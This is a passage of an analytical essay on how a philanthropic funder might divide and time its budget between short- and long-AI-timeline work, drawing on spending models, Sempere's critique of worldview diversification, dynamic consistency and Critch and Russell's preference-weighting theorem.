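It isn't clear which case matters more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares a future in which AI automates its own research by the end of 2027 with one in which it does so by the end of 2035, assuming no AI takeover in either. It estimates that the future would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize control of the world's resources. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better, and the sixth row of the table uses this range.

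The researchers also thought there might be more takeover risk to remove on short timelines, which would favor working on them. They concluded that people who can do useful research or policy work immediately should focus on short timelines, and that funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, since a sudden transition leaves little time to hire people and spend large sums well. They warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made work on short timelines look more valuable. Their estimate therefore only weakly supports moving a share by a few points in either direction.

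A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought argued instead that the short case offers more, because short timelines are riskier, most interventions can achieve more in riskier worlds, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. The commenter also thought that work aimed at short timelines would remain more useful if timelines turned out to be long than work aimed at long timelines would if they turned out to be short.

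Such carry-over can matter more than the stakes do. Suppose that if AI comes late, a dollar of short-timeline work does half as much good as a dollar of long-timeline work. The best short-timeline share is then twice the credence in short timelines, as in the last row of the table. At a credence of 50%, the funder should put its whole budget into short-timeline work, even though it thinks AI is just as likely to come late. The one-half figure is illustrative, but a funder could learn more about its ideal share by estimating the real figure than by refining its median date.

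In the model, the funder's best split also depends on what other donors do. Suppose the rest of the field also spends $100 million a year. At a credence of 50% in short timelines, each kind of work should receive $100 million in total. If the other donors still give 20% of their money to short-timeline work, the funder should give it $80 million. If they have already raised their share to 80%, the funder should give it $20 million. A funder whose credence has risen from 20% to 50% can therefore be right to leave its own short-timeline share at 20%.

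### Money that can wait

So far the example assumes that the funder spends each year's budget in that year. Money for long-timeline work can wait, because if AI comes late there will be other chances to spend it, but money for short-timeline work has to be spent soon.

Suppose the funder has $100 million now and will have another $100 million later, and that in the short case AI arrives before the second sum is of any use. If AI hasn't arrived by then, the funder knows it is in the long case and spends the whole second sum on long-timeline work. The share of the combined $200 million that goes to short-timeline work should then equal the funder's credence in short timelines, and all of it has to come from the first sum. At a credence of 20%, the funder should spend $40 million on short-timeline work now, and at 50%, the full $100 million.

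This assumes that money does as much good spent later as spent now. Forethought's researchers cautioned that postponing all long-timeline work has drawbacks, and a research field that starts late has less time to grow. If a long-timeline dollar does half as much good when spent later, the best short-timeline sums fall to $30 million and $75 million. Either way, a funder can sensibly put more than half of this year's money into short-timeline work even if it thinks short timelines are less than 50% likely.

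A related question is how fast to spend money already set aside for AI. The most detailed published attempt to answer it is *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). The paper models a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk and splits it between safety research and influence over AI developers. Both have diminishing returns, and unspent money earns interest. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence build up, so spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the funder's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

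Under their middle assumption about how hard it is to make AGI safe, the best schedule was to spend about 30% of the funder's capital a year over the 2020s if the median date for AGI was 2030, about 12% if it was 2040, and about 10% if it was 2050. They estimated that the AI risk community was then spending at most 3%. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule raised the probability of success by at least 39% for a 2030 median, 15% for 2040 and 12% for 2050.

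Timelines matter even more if safety is hard. In that case, the best spending rate fell from 35% a year for a 2030 median to about 8% for a 2040 median. A funder with little money relative to the problem is on the flat early part of the S-curve, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, provided there is time.

Cook and Corlouer's median AGI dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they wrote. A funder in late 2026 with a median of 2034 is about as close to AGI as their most urgent case, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts are much shorter. Cook and Corlouer considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research other people pay for. It also can't compare AI with other causes, and they suggested using it inside a portfolio like Open Philanthropy's.

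Dickens's *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (May 2026) uses a simpler model. It assumes that money is useless after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms everything, and that a donor who knew its date would give equal amounts each year until then. A donor who thinks it equally likely to be 5 or 10 years away can spend half the money evenly over 5 years and the other half evenly over 10. The donor then gives 15% of the original sum each year for 5 years and 5% each year for the next 5. For a smooth distribution with a median of 7 years, the donor would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, because the distribution changes even if the only news is that the singularity hasn't happened yet.

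The same method applies to the $100 million funder's credences, if "short" means 5 years and "long" means 10. At a 20% credence in short timelines, the funder should give 12% of the pot a year, and at 50% it should give 15%. Evidence strong enough to cause that shift therefore speeds up giving by only a quarter. With these two dates, the forecast affects what the money buys much more than how fast the funder gives it.

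Dickens left out investment returns, and a reader objected in the comments that funds betting on AI might return 50% to 100% a year, which would be a strong reason to wait. Dickens replied that a few years of exceptional returns don't show that more will follow. Dickens normally assumes 5% after inflation, and at that rate the schedule barely changes.

The value of money after AI arrives matters more. An earlier model, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, assumes that money left over when AGI arrives can still do good. In that model, the donor spends about 3% a year in the decades around the median AGI date, and less after that if AGI still hasn't come. A donor who expects money to be worthless after the transition should spend several times as fast.

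AI timelines can affect budgets that have nothing to do with AI. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* compares charitable programmes that bring most of their benefit within a year with programmes whose benefit builds up over many years. If AGI might arrive before the later benefits and make them irrelevant, the slower programmes are worth less, and a fast programme that looked worse can become the better choice. A new forecast would then change the grants within a global health bucket but not the bucket's size.

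### Are the inputs good enough?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers well enough to calculate with them. In his 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that most of the probabilities and values in such a calculation would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust", and that it was unclear how much weight to give the result. The same objection applies to the spending models. Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs for the user to choose, and according to the article, Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of the suggested values.

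The loss formula provides a partial reply, because it shows that a funder doesn't need much precision. Suppose the $100 million funder can't tell whether its credence should be 35% or 65%, and settles on a 50% share. If 35% is right, it loses the equivalent of about 4% of its budget, compared with 6% if it had stayed at 20%. If 65% is right, it again loses about 4%, compared with 38% if it had stayed at 20%. Moving to 50% beats staying at 20% whenever the right credence is above about 34%, so to choose between them the funder only needs to know whether its credence should be above that level.

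A funder that keeps its old share because forecasts are unreliable is still relying on a forecast, usually the one it held when it set the share. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, for example, a 20% share is optimal only if the funder's credence in that worldview is 20%.

Grantmakers already use rough numbers in this way. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes how staff estimate the return on each global health grant and compare it with a common bar, which was then about 2,000 times the money spent. For a grant to develop cheaper testing for lead in paint, many of the inputs were guesses with wide ranges, but replacing any one of them with its pessimistic value still left the grant above the bar. More than a year after funding a tuberculosis drug trial, staff thought they should have put its chance of success at 30%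 instead of 40%, and that the grant would bring the treatment forward by three years instead of one. Correcting these large errors, and allowing for a longer wait for the benefits, made the grant look better overall than it had at first.

Open Philanthropy has also approximated the benchmark without estimating a returns curve. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, the funder ranked possible long-termist grants against one another and sometimes ranked the first million dollars of a grant well above the second. Funding such a list from the top until the money runs out makes the last dollar do about equal good everywhere. To set the yearly budget, the funder worked out how much spending would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years, and found that the choice between 20 and 50 made little difference. But many of the 2026 forecasts are far shorter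 than that, and a five-year horizon would make a large difference.

The reply is weaker when the uncertainty is about how returns diminish or how much work carries over from one case to the other. At a credence of 20%, the assumptions in the table give best shares anywhere from 6% to 40%. A funder could look for a policy that does reasonably well across many combinations of inputs. Cook and Corlouer's article includes a later test by Cook, who drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook called the results preliminary because they came from few random draws. They suggest that a funder unsure about nearly all the inputs should still spend faster than the community did in 2022, but much more slowly than the single best-guess model implies for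 a 2030 median.

The reply also assumes that success can be measured in the same unit for both uses of the money, which is reasonable for two kinds of AI work but not for global health and animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare team used a different bar from the rest of the global health division, so even its rough calculations could not show whether a dollar should move between the two areas.

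## Are fixed shares inconsistent over time?

Even if a funder refuses to compare causes, its spending can imply how much of one it would trade for another. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argues that the simplest form of worldview diversification, a constant sum for each cause every year, implies different exchange rates between causes in different years. If so, the funder could get more of everything it values by moving money between years.

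### What a constant sum implies

Sempere calls his two causes green and red and measures the good done by each in its own units. Suppose the funder is choosing between grants of the same size. It makes a green grant that produces 10 greens and turns down a red grant that would have produced 2 reds, as if 10 greens are worth more than 2 reds. It also makes a red grant that produces 3 reds and turns down a green grant that would have produced 5 greens, as if 3 reds are worth more than 5 greens. Across both choices, the funder has acted as if a green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

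The next year, green opportunities are worse and red ones are better, but each cause receives the same sum. Suppose the last green grant now produces 4 greens, while the funder rejects a red grant that would produce 5 reds. The last red grant produces 6 reds, and the best rejected green grant would produce 3 greens. By the same reasoning, these choices imply that a green is worth between 1.25 and 2 reds, so no single exchange rate fits both years.

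Moving one grant's worth of money from red to green in the first year would have meant 3 fewer reds and 5 more greens. Moving the same amount back in the second year would have meant 4 fewer greens and 5 more reds. Over the two years, the funder would have had one more green and two more reds. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits at least one side and harms neither.

The claim about exchange rates is easier to dispute than the claim about the untaken gain. Inferring an exchange rate means treating the yearly split as a judgement about relative worth, which a funder with buckets has deliberately declined to make. The gain exists even if nobody can say how many greens a red is worth, because measuring it only requires comparing greens with greens and reds with reds.

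### Lending between timelines

Now suppose the two causes are short-timeline and long-timeline work, and a separate team spends the same amount each year on each. In year one, the next $10 million does 6 units of good per million in short-timeline work and 3 in long-timeline work. In year two, the figures are reversed. If the long-timeline team lends the other team $10 million in year one and gets it back in year two, each team does 30 more units of good than it would without the loan.

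| | Short-timeline team | Long-timeline team |
|---|---|---|
| Year one: the short-timeline team borrows $10 million | +60 | −30 |
| Year two: it repays $10 million | −30 | +60 |
| Net change | +30 | +30 |

Each team can decide whether to accept the loan by looking only at its own work. A team gains by borrowing if its money will do less good next year than this year, and by lending if its money will do more. If the yields stayed at 6 and 3, neither team would gain or lose from the loan. If they changed to 8 and 2 next year, both would lose.

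Diminishing returns make the gain smaller. With the logarithmic returns of the previous section and a budget of $50 million a year for each team, the $10 million loan gains each team about 21 units instead of 30. The best loan is about $17 million, which gains each team about 25 units. Increasing each team's budget by about 6% in both years would produce the same gain.

Sempere's two-way loan works only if the teams can foresee how the yields will change. They might know, for example, that legislators will draft an AI law this year and that a new research institute will open next year. But they can't foresee a change in their own forecast, because a funder that already knows it will think short timelines less likely next year should think them less likely now. In the earlier example, the evidence has a 32% chance of raising the funder's credence from 20% to 50% and a 68% chance of lowering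 it to about 6%, which averages out at 20%. Unexpected changes in the forecast call for some other arrangement, such as a wager agreed beforehand.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out in the comments on Sempere's post that even a funder with a single worldview has this problem if it spends the same amount every year, so the problem isn't really about worldviews. His solution was to let money move between years within each worldview's budget. In the example, the short-timeline team would spend $10 million of next year's money now and the long-timeline team would save $10 million, which results in the same spending as the loan.

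Open Philanthropy had already proposed a similar plan in 2018, in which each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. Sempere quoted that passage as evidence of inconsistent values, but the plan also removes much of the waste that comes from spending a constant sum each year. He accepted Ngo's point but added that some worthwhile trades involve betting a whole budget, which a team can't do by borrowing from its own future budgets.

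### Waste and inconsistency

A funder can leave a gain untaken without being dynamically inconsistent. It is dynamically inconsistent if it plans for a future situation and then, when that situation arises, prefers to do something else although nothing unforeseen has happened. Testing for this requires knowing what the funder planned, what it prefers once in the situation, and whether anything unforeseen has happened.

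Suppose the funder with $100 million a year and a 20% credence in short timelines commits 20% of its budget to short-timeline work for five years, whatever happens. If the evidence then appears, the funder's credence rises to 50% but the share stays at 20%. Averaged over the chances that the evidence does or doesn't appear, ignoring it wastes the equivalent of about 12% of a year's budget. But the funder is consistent over time, because it follows its plan every year. The plan was poor, and the funder could have seen that when making it.

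A funder is inconsistent over time if it calls the share fixed but expects to reopen it whenever forecasts shift. Its stated plan is to stay at 20% if the evidence appears, but when the evidence does appear, it wants 50%. It can't claim to be surprised, because it gave that outcome a 32% chance.

Other people may have relied on the stated plan. The funder told long-timeline grantees to expect $80 million a year between them, when they faced a 32% chance of $50 million and a 68% chance of $94 million. The average is still $80 million, but a research institute that hired because of the announcement had a 32% chance of seeing its field's funding fall by more than a third. The funder could have spent the same amounts and been consistent by announcing at the start that the share would be 20% until the evidence settled the matter.

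Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan mostly passes this test. It described its conclusions as reasonably likely to guide giving for one to five years, but said they "could still easily change".

The same document leaned towards keeping the budget for criminal justice reform for at least several years. Sempere later said he wouldn't expect a "U-turn on criminal justice" from worldviews that were trading with one another. Ngo replied that under any scheme a funder should expect to change course when it has new thoughts. By the strict definition, Ngo is right if the thoughts were new, but outsiders can seldom check that.

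### Why Bayesian updating keeps to the plan

A funder that maximises expected value and updates by Bayes' rule can move $30 million in a day without departing from its plan. Picture again 100 possible worlds, 20 with short timelines and 80 with long ones, in which the evidence appears in 16 of each. In January, before the evidence, the funder decides what it would do in the 32 worlds where it appears. With logarithmic returns, it chooses the short-timeline share s that makes this as large as possible:

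16 ln(s) + 16 ln(1 − s)

The answer is one half. In June the evidence arrives, the funder's credence is now 50%, and it maximises this instead:

0.5 ln(s) + 0.5 ln(1 − s)

This is the January expression divided by 32, so the answer is again one half. Updating by Bayes' rule removes the worlds that the evidence has excluded and keeps the relative weights of the others the same. The choice that looked best for the remaining worlds in January therefore still looks best in June, and the share has changed as planned.

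Other ways of updating break the match. A funder that overreacts to the evidence and reaches a credence of 80% will want a share of 80%, although in January it thought 50% would be right in this situation. The philosophers Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, give an example of how this can lose money. Someone gives a Mars rover a 40% chance of launching and a 30% chance of landing, and so should be 75% confident of a landing once it has launched. That makes $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the rover lands and is refunded if it never launches. Suppose the person buys the ticket, the rover launches, and their confidence in a landing is then only 50%. They will now sell the ticket for $50, losing $25 whether or not the rover lands.

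### Drift and promises

Credences can also move without any evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends the principle that nobody should revise a belief because of news they already knew they would receive. He imagines people who knowingly have perfect duplicates of themselves made and then begin to doubt whether they are the originals. On Monday they would pay 90 cents for a claim worth $1 if they once went to school. By Saturday they are no longer sure that their memories are real, and they would sell the claim back for 60 cents. They are certain to lose 30 cents even though they learn nothing unexpected.

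A funder can face a more ordinary version of this problem after a few months among people who expect AI soon. Suppose its credence that AI will come soon drifts from 20% to 50% without new evidence, and it moves $30 million to match. By its original credence, that year's spending does only as much good as a budget about 18% smaller with the original split. Drift of this size is plausible, since Ajeya Cotra thought her own published figures would have been meaningfully different on another day. If the funder can predict the drift, it has a reason either to change its credence now or to distrust the later one.

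Even a perfect Bayesian can be dynamically inconsistent in the strict sense if its plan includes a promise, because it may later prefer to break that promise. For example, an institute might hire researchers for slow, long-timeline projects only if a funder guarantees it $10 million a year for five years, and the funder might decide that the guarantee is worth giving. By year three, the institute has hired its staff, evidence for short timelines has appeared, and the money would now do more good elsewhere. The funder foresaw this possibility and has updated correctly, but it would still prefer to stop paying. The guarantee has already had its effect on the institute, so that benefit no longer counts when the funder decides where the next dollar should go.

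The funder will keep paying if it expects to lose future grantees by breaking its promise, or if it thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself. It is less clear whether maximising alone would lead it to keep its promise. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) asks whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, recommends keeping promises or breaking them when that would free people to do what they currently think is best. He thinks the answer is at best unclear, and that utilitarians disagree about it.

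### Whose beliefs have to agree?

The discussion so far has assumed that a funder's choices in June should be consistent with its views in January. Some philosophers reject this assumption. Brian Hedden argues that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given one's present perspective, a general approach that Sarah Moss calls time-slice epistemology. On this view, a funder whose forecast kept changing for no reason would have made no mistake, as long as each forecast was sensible at the time.

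Schwarz considers this position strikingly revisionary. He asks readers to imagine a creature made by stitching together one-second segments of many rational people in random order. Each segment would be sensible, but nobody would recognise the whole as a rational agent. In his everyday example, you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and then take one out. You should believe that one is left, which requires you to retain what you learned from the first observation. Schwarz is describing ideally rational agents, though, and he accepts that people with limited memories may do well to forget things.

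David Christensen raised a different objection in 1991, which Easwaran and Stern discuss at length. He imagines that he and his wife share a bank account and disagree about the weather. He gives rain a 25% chance and she gives it 50%. A bookmaker offers him a bet in which he loses $3 if it rains and wins $1 if it doesn't, and offers her one in which she wins $2 if it rains and loses $2 if it doesn't. Each bet is fair given the forecast of the person taking it, but together they lose the couple $1 whatever the weather. Still, it seems absurd to say that spouses must agree about rain. Christensen concludes that if a guaranteed loss doesn't prove that two people must agree, it doesn't prove that one person must agree with their earlier self.

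Darrell Rowbottom drew the opposite lesson, that a couple who have joint savings and can easily talk would be foolish to keep betting like this. Easwaran and Stern side mostly with Rowbottom. They propose that people, or the same person at different times, are under pressure to have beliefs that fit together when they share something they value and can coordinate. A couple buying dinner together should agree about the weather before one of them buys a picnic and the other a roast. Politicians from rival parties needn't agree, and neither need a politician and a supportive billionaire who is legally barred from coordinating with the campaign.

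By this standard, a foundation's decisions in 2026 and 2031 should usually be consistent with each other, even if most of the staff have changed, because the foundation has a continuing purpose and written records. If its founders' values changed, the pressure to be consistent would weaken.

The standard also distinguishes timeline buckets from buckets based on different values. A global health team and an animal welfare team may disagree about what matters, but short-timeline and long-timeline teams usually want the same outcome, spend from the same endowment and can talk to each other every day. If one team pays doctoral students to finish their degrees while the other pays them to drop out and start work now, the foundation is funding conflicting plans for the same goal.

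Separate beliefs also make such teams less accurate. Suppose one team gives short timelines a 20% chance and the other gives them 60%. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares the gap between each credence and the truth. The two teams' errors add up to 0.80 if timelines turn out to be short and 0.40 if they turn out to be long. If both teams had said 40%, the totals would have been lower in both cases, at 0.72 and 0.32.

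This doesn't mean the foundation should merge the teams. Easwaran and Stern note that other philosophers have argued for diversity of opinion within groups, and they don't know how to weigh that against coherence. They suggest that people can reason from a supposition without believing it. They also mention "institutional credences", which members of a group use when acting together while keeping their private views. A short-timelines team could therefore plan as though AI will arrive by 2030 while the foundation sets the team's budget using a lower, agreed probability.

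### Other replies to Sempere

Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter on Sempere's post, objected that total funding changes from year to year. When a major donor disappears, as happened when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the next dollar should do more good everywhere, so a funder can't hold its standards constant. But Sempere's complaint is about how much good the next dollar does in one cause relative to another. With logarithmic returns, halving every cause's budget doubles the good the next dollar does in each, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio shifts if one cause has a guaranteed sum and another absorbs the whole cut. Tadepalli's objection is therefore a good reason to fix percentages instead of sums.

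Tadepalli also argued that organisations need steady funding, and that few animal welfare groups could survive if their field received $100 million one year, $20 million the next and $300 million the year after. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years instead of continuously. Equalising the value of grants across years would also require forecasts of future funding, which he admitted nobody was equipped to make.

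Sempere himself acknowledged that comparisons between causes are poor. He considered estimation fairly advanced in global health, just beginning in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative long-term work, and wrote that comparing all of them was not yet possible. He thought better methods would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. The loan requires only that each team compare its own grants this year with those it will make next year. For new kinds of AI work, even that comparison can be little more than a guess.

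The commenter MichaelStJules argued that better estimates wouldn't remove the problem of choosing a unit, and that buckets should represent moral views instead of causes. Sempere had imagined a world where the only animal left was a koala, which would receive the entire animal budget. MichaelStJules replied that someone who cares about animals usually cares about people at least as much, and so would spend the money on people. Sempere said it was a good point, related to this one, that Open Philanthropy's bucket was animal-inclusive and not animal-only.

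A fixed share for a timeline bucket stops making sense once the bucket's date passes. Suppose a funder reserves 20% for work that matters only if transformative AI arrives by 2030, and 2031 begins without it. If the bucket is defined by its projects, the funder keeps paying for projects that can no longer serve their purpose. If it is defined by a belief about dates, the belief is now false and the share should be zero.

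Ngo's broadest reply was that every policy has unappealing results and that these get worse as a funder approaches pure maximisation. He relied on a 2022 post in which Karnofsky argued that anyone who maximises one thing will neglect whatever it leaves out, a serious danger when nobody can define or measure "the good". Karnofsky doubted that people could avoid this by "just maximizing correctly". He thought trust in a whole community of utilitarians would suffer even if only a fifth of them concluded that the theory permitted deception.

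Sempere answered that this argument supports restraint in general, not worldview buckets in particular. A funder could instead rule out fraud absolutely or optimise less intensely. Sempere seems right about the loan, since a funder can move $10 million from one year to another without becoming fanatical. Karnofsky's warning is a stronger objection to replacing the buckets with a single scale.

Ngo's most specific worry was that people who hold the AI-risk worldview may become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay it when they calm down. The budgets are separate partly to protect animal work in case those people are badly wrong, so the lenders can't assume that alarm is as likely to fall as to rise. If people update correctly, their alarm should not rise predictably, but a lender can't easily tell a run of surprising evidence from a habit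 of overreacting.

The AI Futures Project's record would not settle the question, since its forecasts moved later at the end of 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Ngo suggested that people who hold the AI-risk worldview could state in advance what would make them more or less alarmed, though he warned that working out the right predictions would take a lot of new thinking.

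## Can the shares be agreed so that they adjust themselves?

Ngo's worry about repeated borrowing would matter less if the worldviews agreed beforehand how each kind of news would change their budgets. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what form such an agreement must take when the parties disagree about the facts. They had in mind two people or countries that jointly own an AI system, but their result covers any agent that follows a set policy on behalf of several parties, including a corporation. A foundation that spends money for two worldviews fits that description.

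### Betting on a cake

In the main example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will divide it between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second rule.

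A robot that gives each person's wishes a fixed weight can't follow that rule. The colour makes no difference to how much either of them enjoys the cake, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it cuts every cake in half. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time. For each of them to expect 27, the weights have to depend on the colour.

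Critch and Russell proved that this holds in general. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if it leaves no Pareto improvement to be made, with each party judging by its own beliefs. In any such arrangement, the agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability which that party had given to whatever the agent then observed. For two parties,

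new weight odds = old weight odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares the probabilities the two parties gave to the observation. Starting from equal weights, a red cake changes the odds to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Her weight is now 90%, so she gets the whole cake. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but it changes how much influence each party has, not what anyone believes.

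If the parties hold the same beliefs, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the weights never change, but spending still can. Suppose two worldviews have equal weights, agree about every probability and have returns proportional to the square root of spending. If they learn that one worldview's money will do twice as much good as before, its best share rises from 50% to 80%, with the weights still equal.

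The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch noted in an earlier version of the work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. A funder needs another rule to set the weights, and the usual suggestion is shares in proportion to its credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant call this Proportionality in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

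### The same bet with a budget

The same method works if Alice and Bob are a short-timeline team and a long-timeline team, and the cake is a budget of $100 million. The short-timeline team starts with a 20% share and the long-timeline team with 80%. The short-timeline team gives a certain AI advance an 80% chance of appearing this year, and the long-timeline team gives it 20%. Assuming logarithmic returns, if the advance appears, the weights become 20 × 0.8 = 16 and 80 × 0.2 = 16, so each team gets half the money. If it doesn't appear, the weights become 20 × 0.2 = 4 and 80 × 0.8 = 64, and the short-timeline team's share falls to about 6%.

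A single funder with a 20% credence in short timelines got the same splits from Bayes' rule. Here, nobody has to revise a credence after the event or persuade the losing team that it was wrong.

The teams could get the same result with an ordinary bet. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies markets in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. It assumes that every trader bets to make their money grow as fast as possible over time, like the gambler in Kelly's horse race. The price is then the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Once the outcome is known, each trader's share of the wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability that this trader is right.

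For the two teams, the price is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 cents. At that price, the short-timeline team stakes about $14 million on the advance and the long-timeline team stakes $30 million against it. If the advance appears, the short-timeline team's funds rise from $20 million to $50 million, half the budget. If not, they fall to about $6 million.

The result holds even if neither side changes its mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with fixed beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was spread across the bettors almost exactly as a Bayesian observer would have spread probability across their beliefs. They also proved that, over any number of events, the market's forecasts can trail the best bettor's by at most a fixed amount that depends on that bettor's starting wealth.

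But repeated bets can nearly wipe out a worldview's share. If three such advances appear in a row, the short-timeline team's share rises from 20% to 94%. If none of the three appears, it falls below half a percent. A funder that wants to keep staff and contacts in both fields would have to limit the stakes. If each team bets half as much, the short-timeline share goes from 20% to 35% if the advance appears and to 13% if it doesn't. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that betting half as much is the same as averaging one's own probability with the market's, so smaller stakes suit a team that thinks the other team might know something it doesn't.

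### Do both sides really gain?

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Sharing gives each of them 20, while the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing. Because the bet gives them 30 in total and sharing gives them 40, no single probability of red makes the bet better than sharing for both. For example, a bystander who thinks red and green equally likely expects the bet to give each of them 15.

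Economists call this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates it with an amendment that some voters want to pass and others want to block. Each group believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side, so both expect to win under a two-thirds majority rule and support it.

This is a serious objection to bets between worldviews with different values. Suppose a global health team has 80% of a budget and a catastrophic-risk team has 20%. Each has logarithmic returns that don't depend on AI news, and they make the bet described above. By its own probabilities, the risk team thinks the bet is as good as a guaranteed share of about 33%, and the health team thinks it is as good as 83%. But if the foundation gives the advance a 32% chance, it should think the bet is only as good as a guaranteed share of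 about 12% for the risk team and 77% for the health team. Both teams prefer the bet to their original shares, but the foundation expects both to do less good with it.

Timeline teams are different because the outcome they bet on is also evidence about whose work matters. In the simple model, short-timeline grants do good only if timelines are short, and in that case the advance has an 80% chance of appearing. A foundation with a 20% credence in short timelines therefore also expects to gain from following the agreement, by as much as if it kept the original shares and had a budget about 13% larger.

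Critch discussed a reading of the weights that helps explain the difference, in which they are beliefs about a hidden variable that determines both how the world works and whose values are correct. He found this a bit unnatural because it mixes questions of fact with questions of value. But timeline teams usually share their values, so for them the hidden variable is just the date.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts an older result in economics that supports the same conclusion. Hylland and Zeckhauser, and later Mongin, studied groups whose members disagree about facts. They showed that if such a group respects every unanimous preference and also behaves like one rational person with a single set of beliefs and values, one member ends up as a dictator. Critch and Russell's arrangement respects unanimity without a dictator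 because its priorities change with what happens. A foundation that wants stable values of its own will sometimes have to refuse a bet that all its teams would accept.

Critch and Russell also assumed that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own. Two teams in the same office should therefore compare evidence before they bet. According to Critch, if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, his opinion is valuable information, and she might even give up some of her weight to learn what he knows. If the teams agree more after comparing evidence, they will have less to bet on.

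### Counting the evidence twice

An agreement that adjusts the shares automatically has to replace the funder's own updating on the same evidence, because a funder that does both can easily move the shares too far.

Suppose the advance appears and the agreement raises the short-timelines share from 20% to 50%. At its annual review, the funder treats the current shares as its credences and updates them on the year's events. The advance has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the funder moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and raises the share to 80%. It has now counted the same evidence twice, though each step looks reasonable. Its credence in short timelines should be 50%, and at that credence a share of 80% wastes the equivalent of 20% of the budget, as much as staying at 20% would have.

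To avoid this, the funder can record its credence at the start of the agreement and always update from that figure. In the example, the funder would start from 20%, apply the evidence once and find that the agreement had already adjusted the shares correctly.

The two kinds of change are easier to separate when the shares are divided among moral worldviews. Faster AI progress is not evidence about how much chickens or future generations matter, so the agreement can respond to AI news while the funder changes its credences only in response to moral arguments. This doesn't work for timeline buckets, because AI news is also evidence about which timeline is correct.

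In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy listed the amount at stake under each worldview separately from the deals that worldviews might make with one another, but added that a funder could also treat the stakes as a kind of deal. A funder that raised a worldview's share under both headings for the same reason would be counting that reason twice, even without a formal bet.

### Fairness agreements, wagers and loans

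Open Philanthropy imagined a deal between the long-termist and near-termist worldviews. If the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years seemed to rise above X%, the long-termist buckets would get more than their original allocation. If it seemed to fall below Y%, the near-termist buckets would get more. Open Philanthropy thought it was easy to imagine values of X and Y that would benefit both sides.

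This deal can work even if the two sides agree about every probability. Suppose each has half the budget, returns follow the square root of spending, and both see a 50% chance of an alarming risk estimate. An alarm would double the good done by the long-termist bucket's money. They agree to give this bucket 65% of the budget after an alarm and 30% without one. Judged by each side's own values, the deal is worth as much as 4% more money for the long-termist bucket and 2% more for the near-termist bucket. The long-termist bucket receives slightly less than half the budget on average, but it gets more when its money does the most good.

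These gains are small compared with what the two sides think they can win when they bet on a disagreement, but they aren't spurious.

Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* treats moral uncertainty as a negotiation between "sub-agents", each committed to one moral theory and holding money in proportion to the person's credence in it. In one example, a person has 60% credence in a theory that favours reducing existential risk and 40% in one that favours fighting global poverty. The post concludes that the sub-agents have nothing to trade, so each spends its own money. But they do have something to trade if they can make a deal before they know how serious the risk is.

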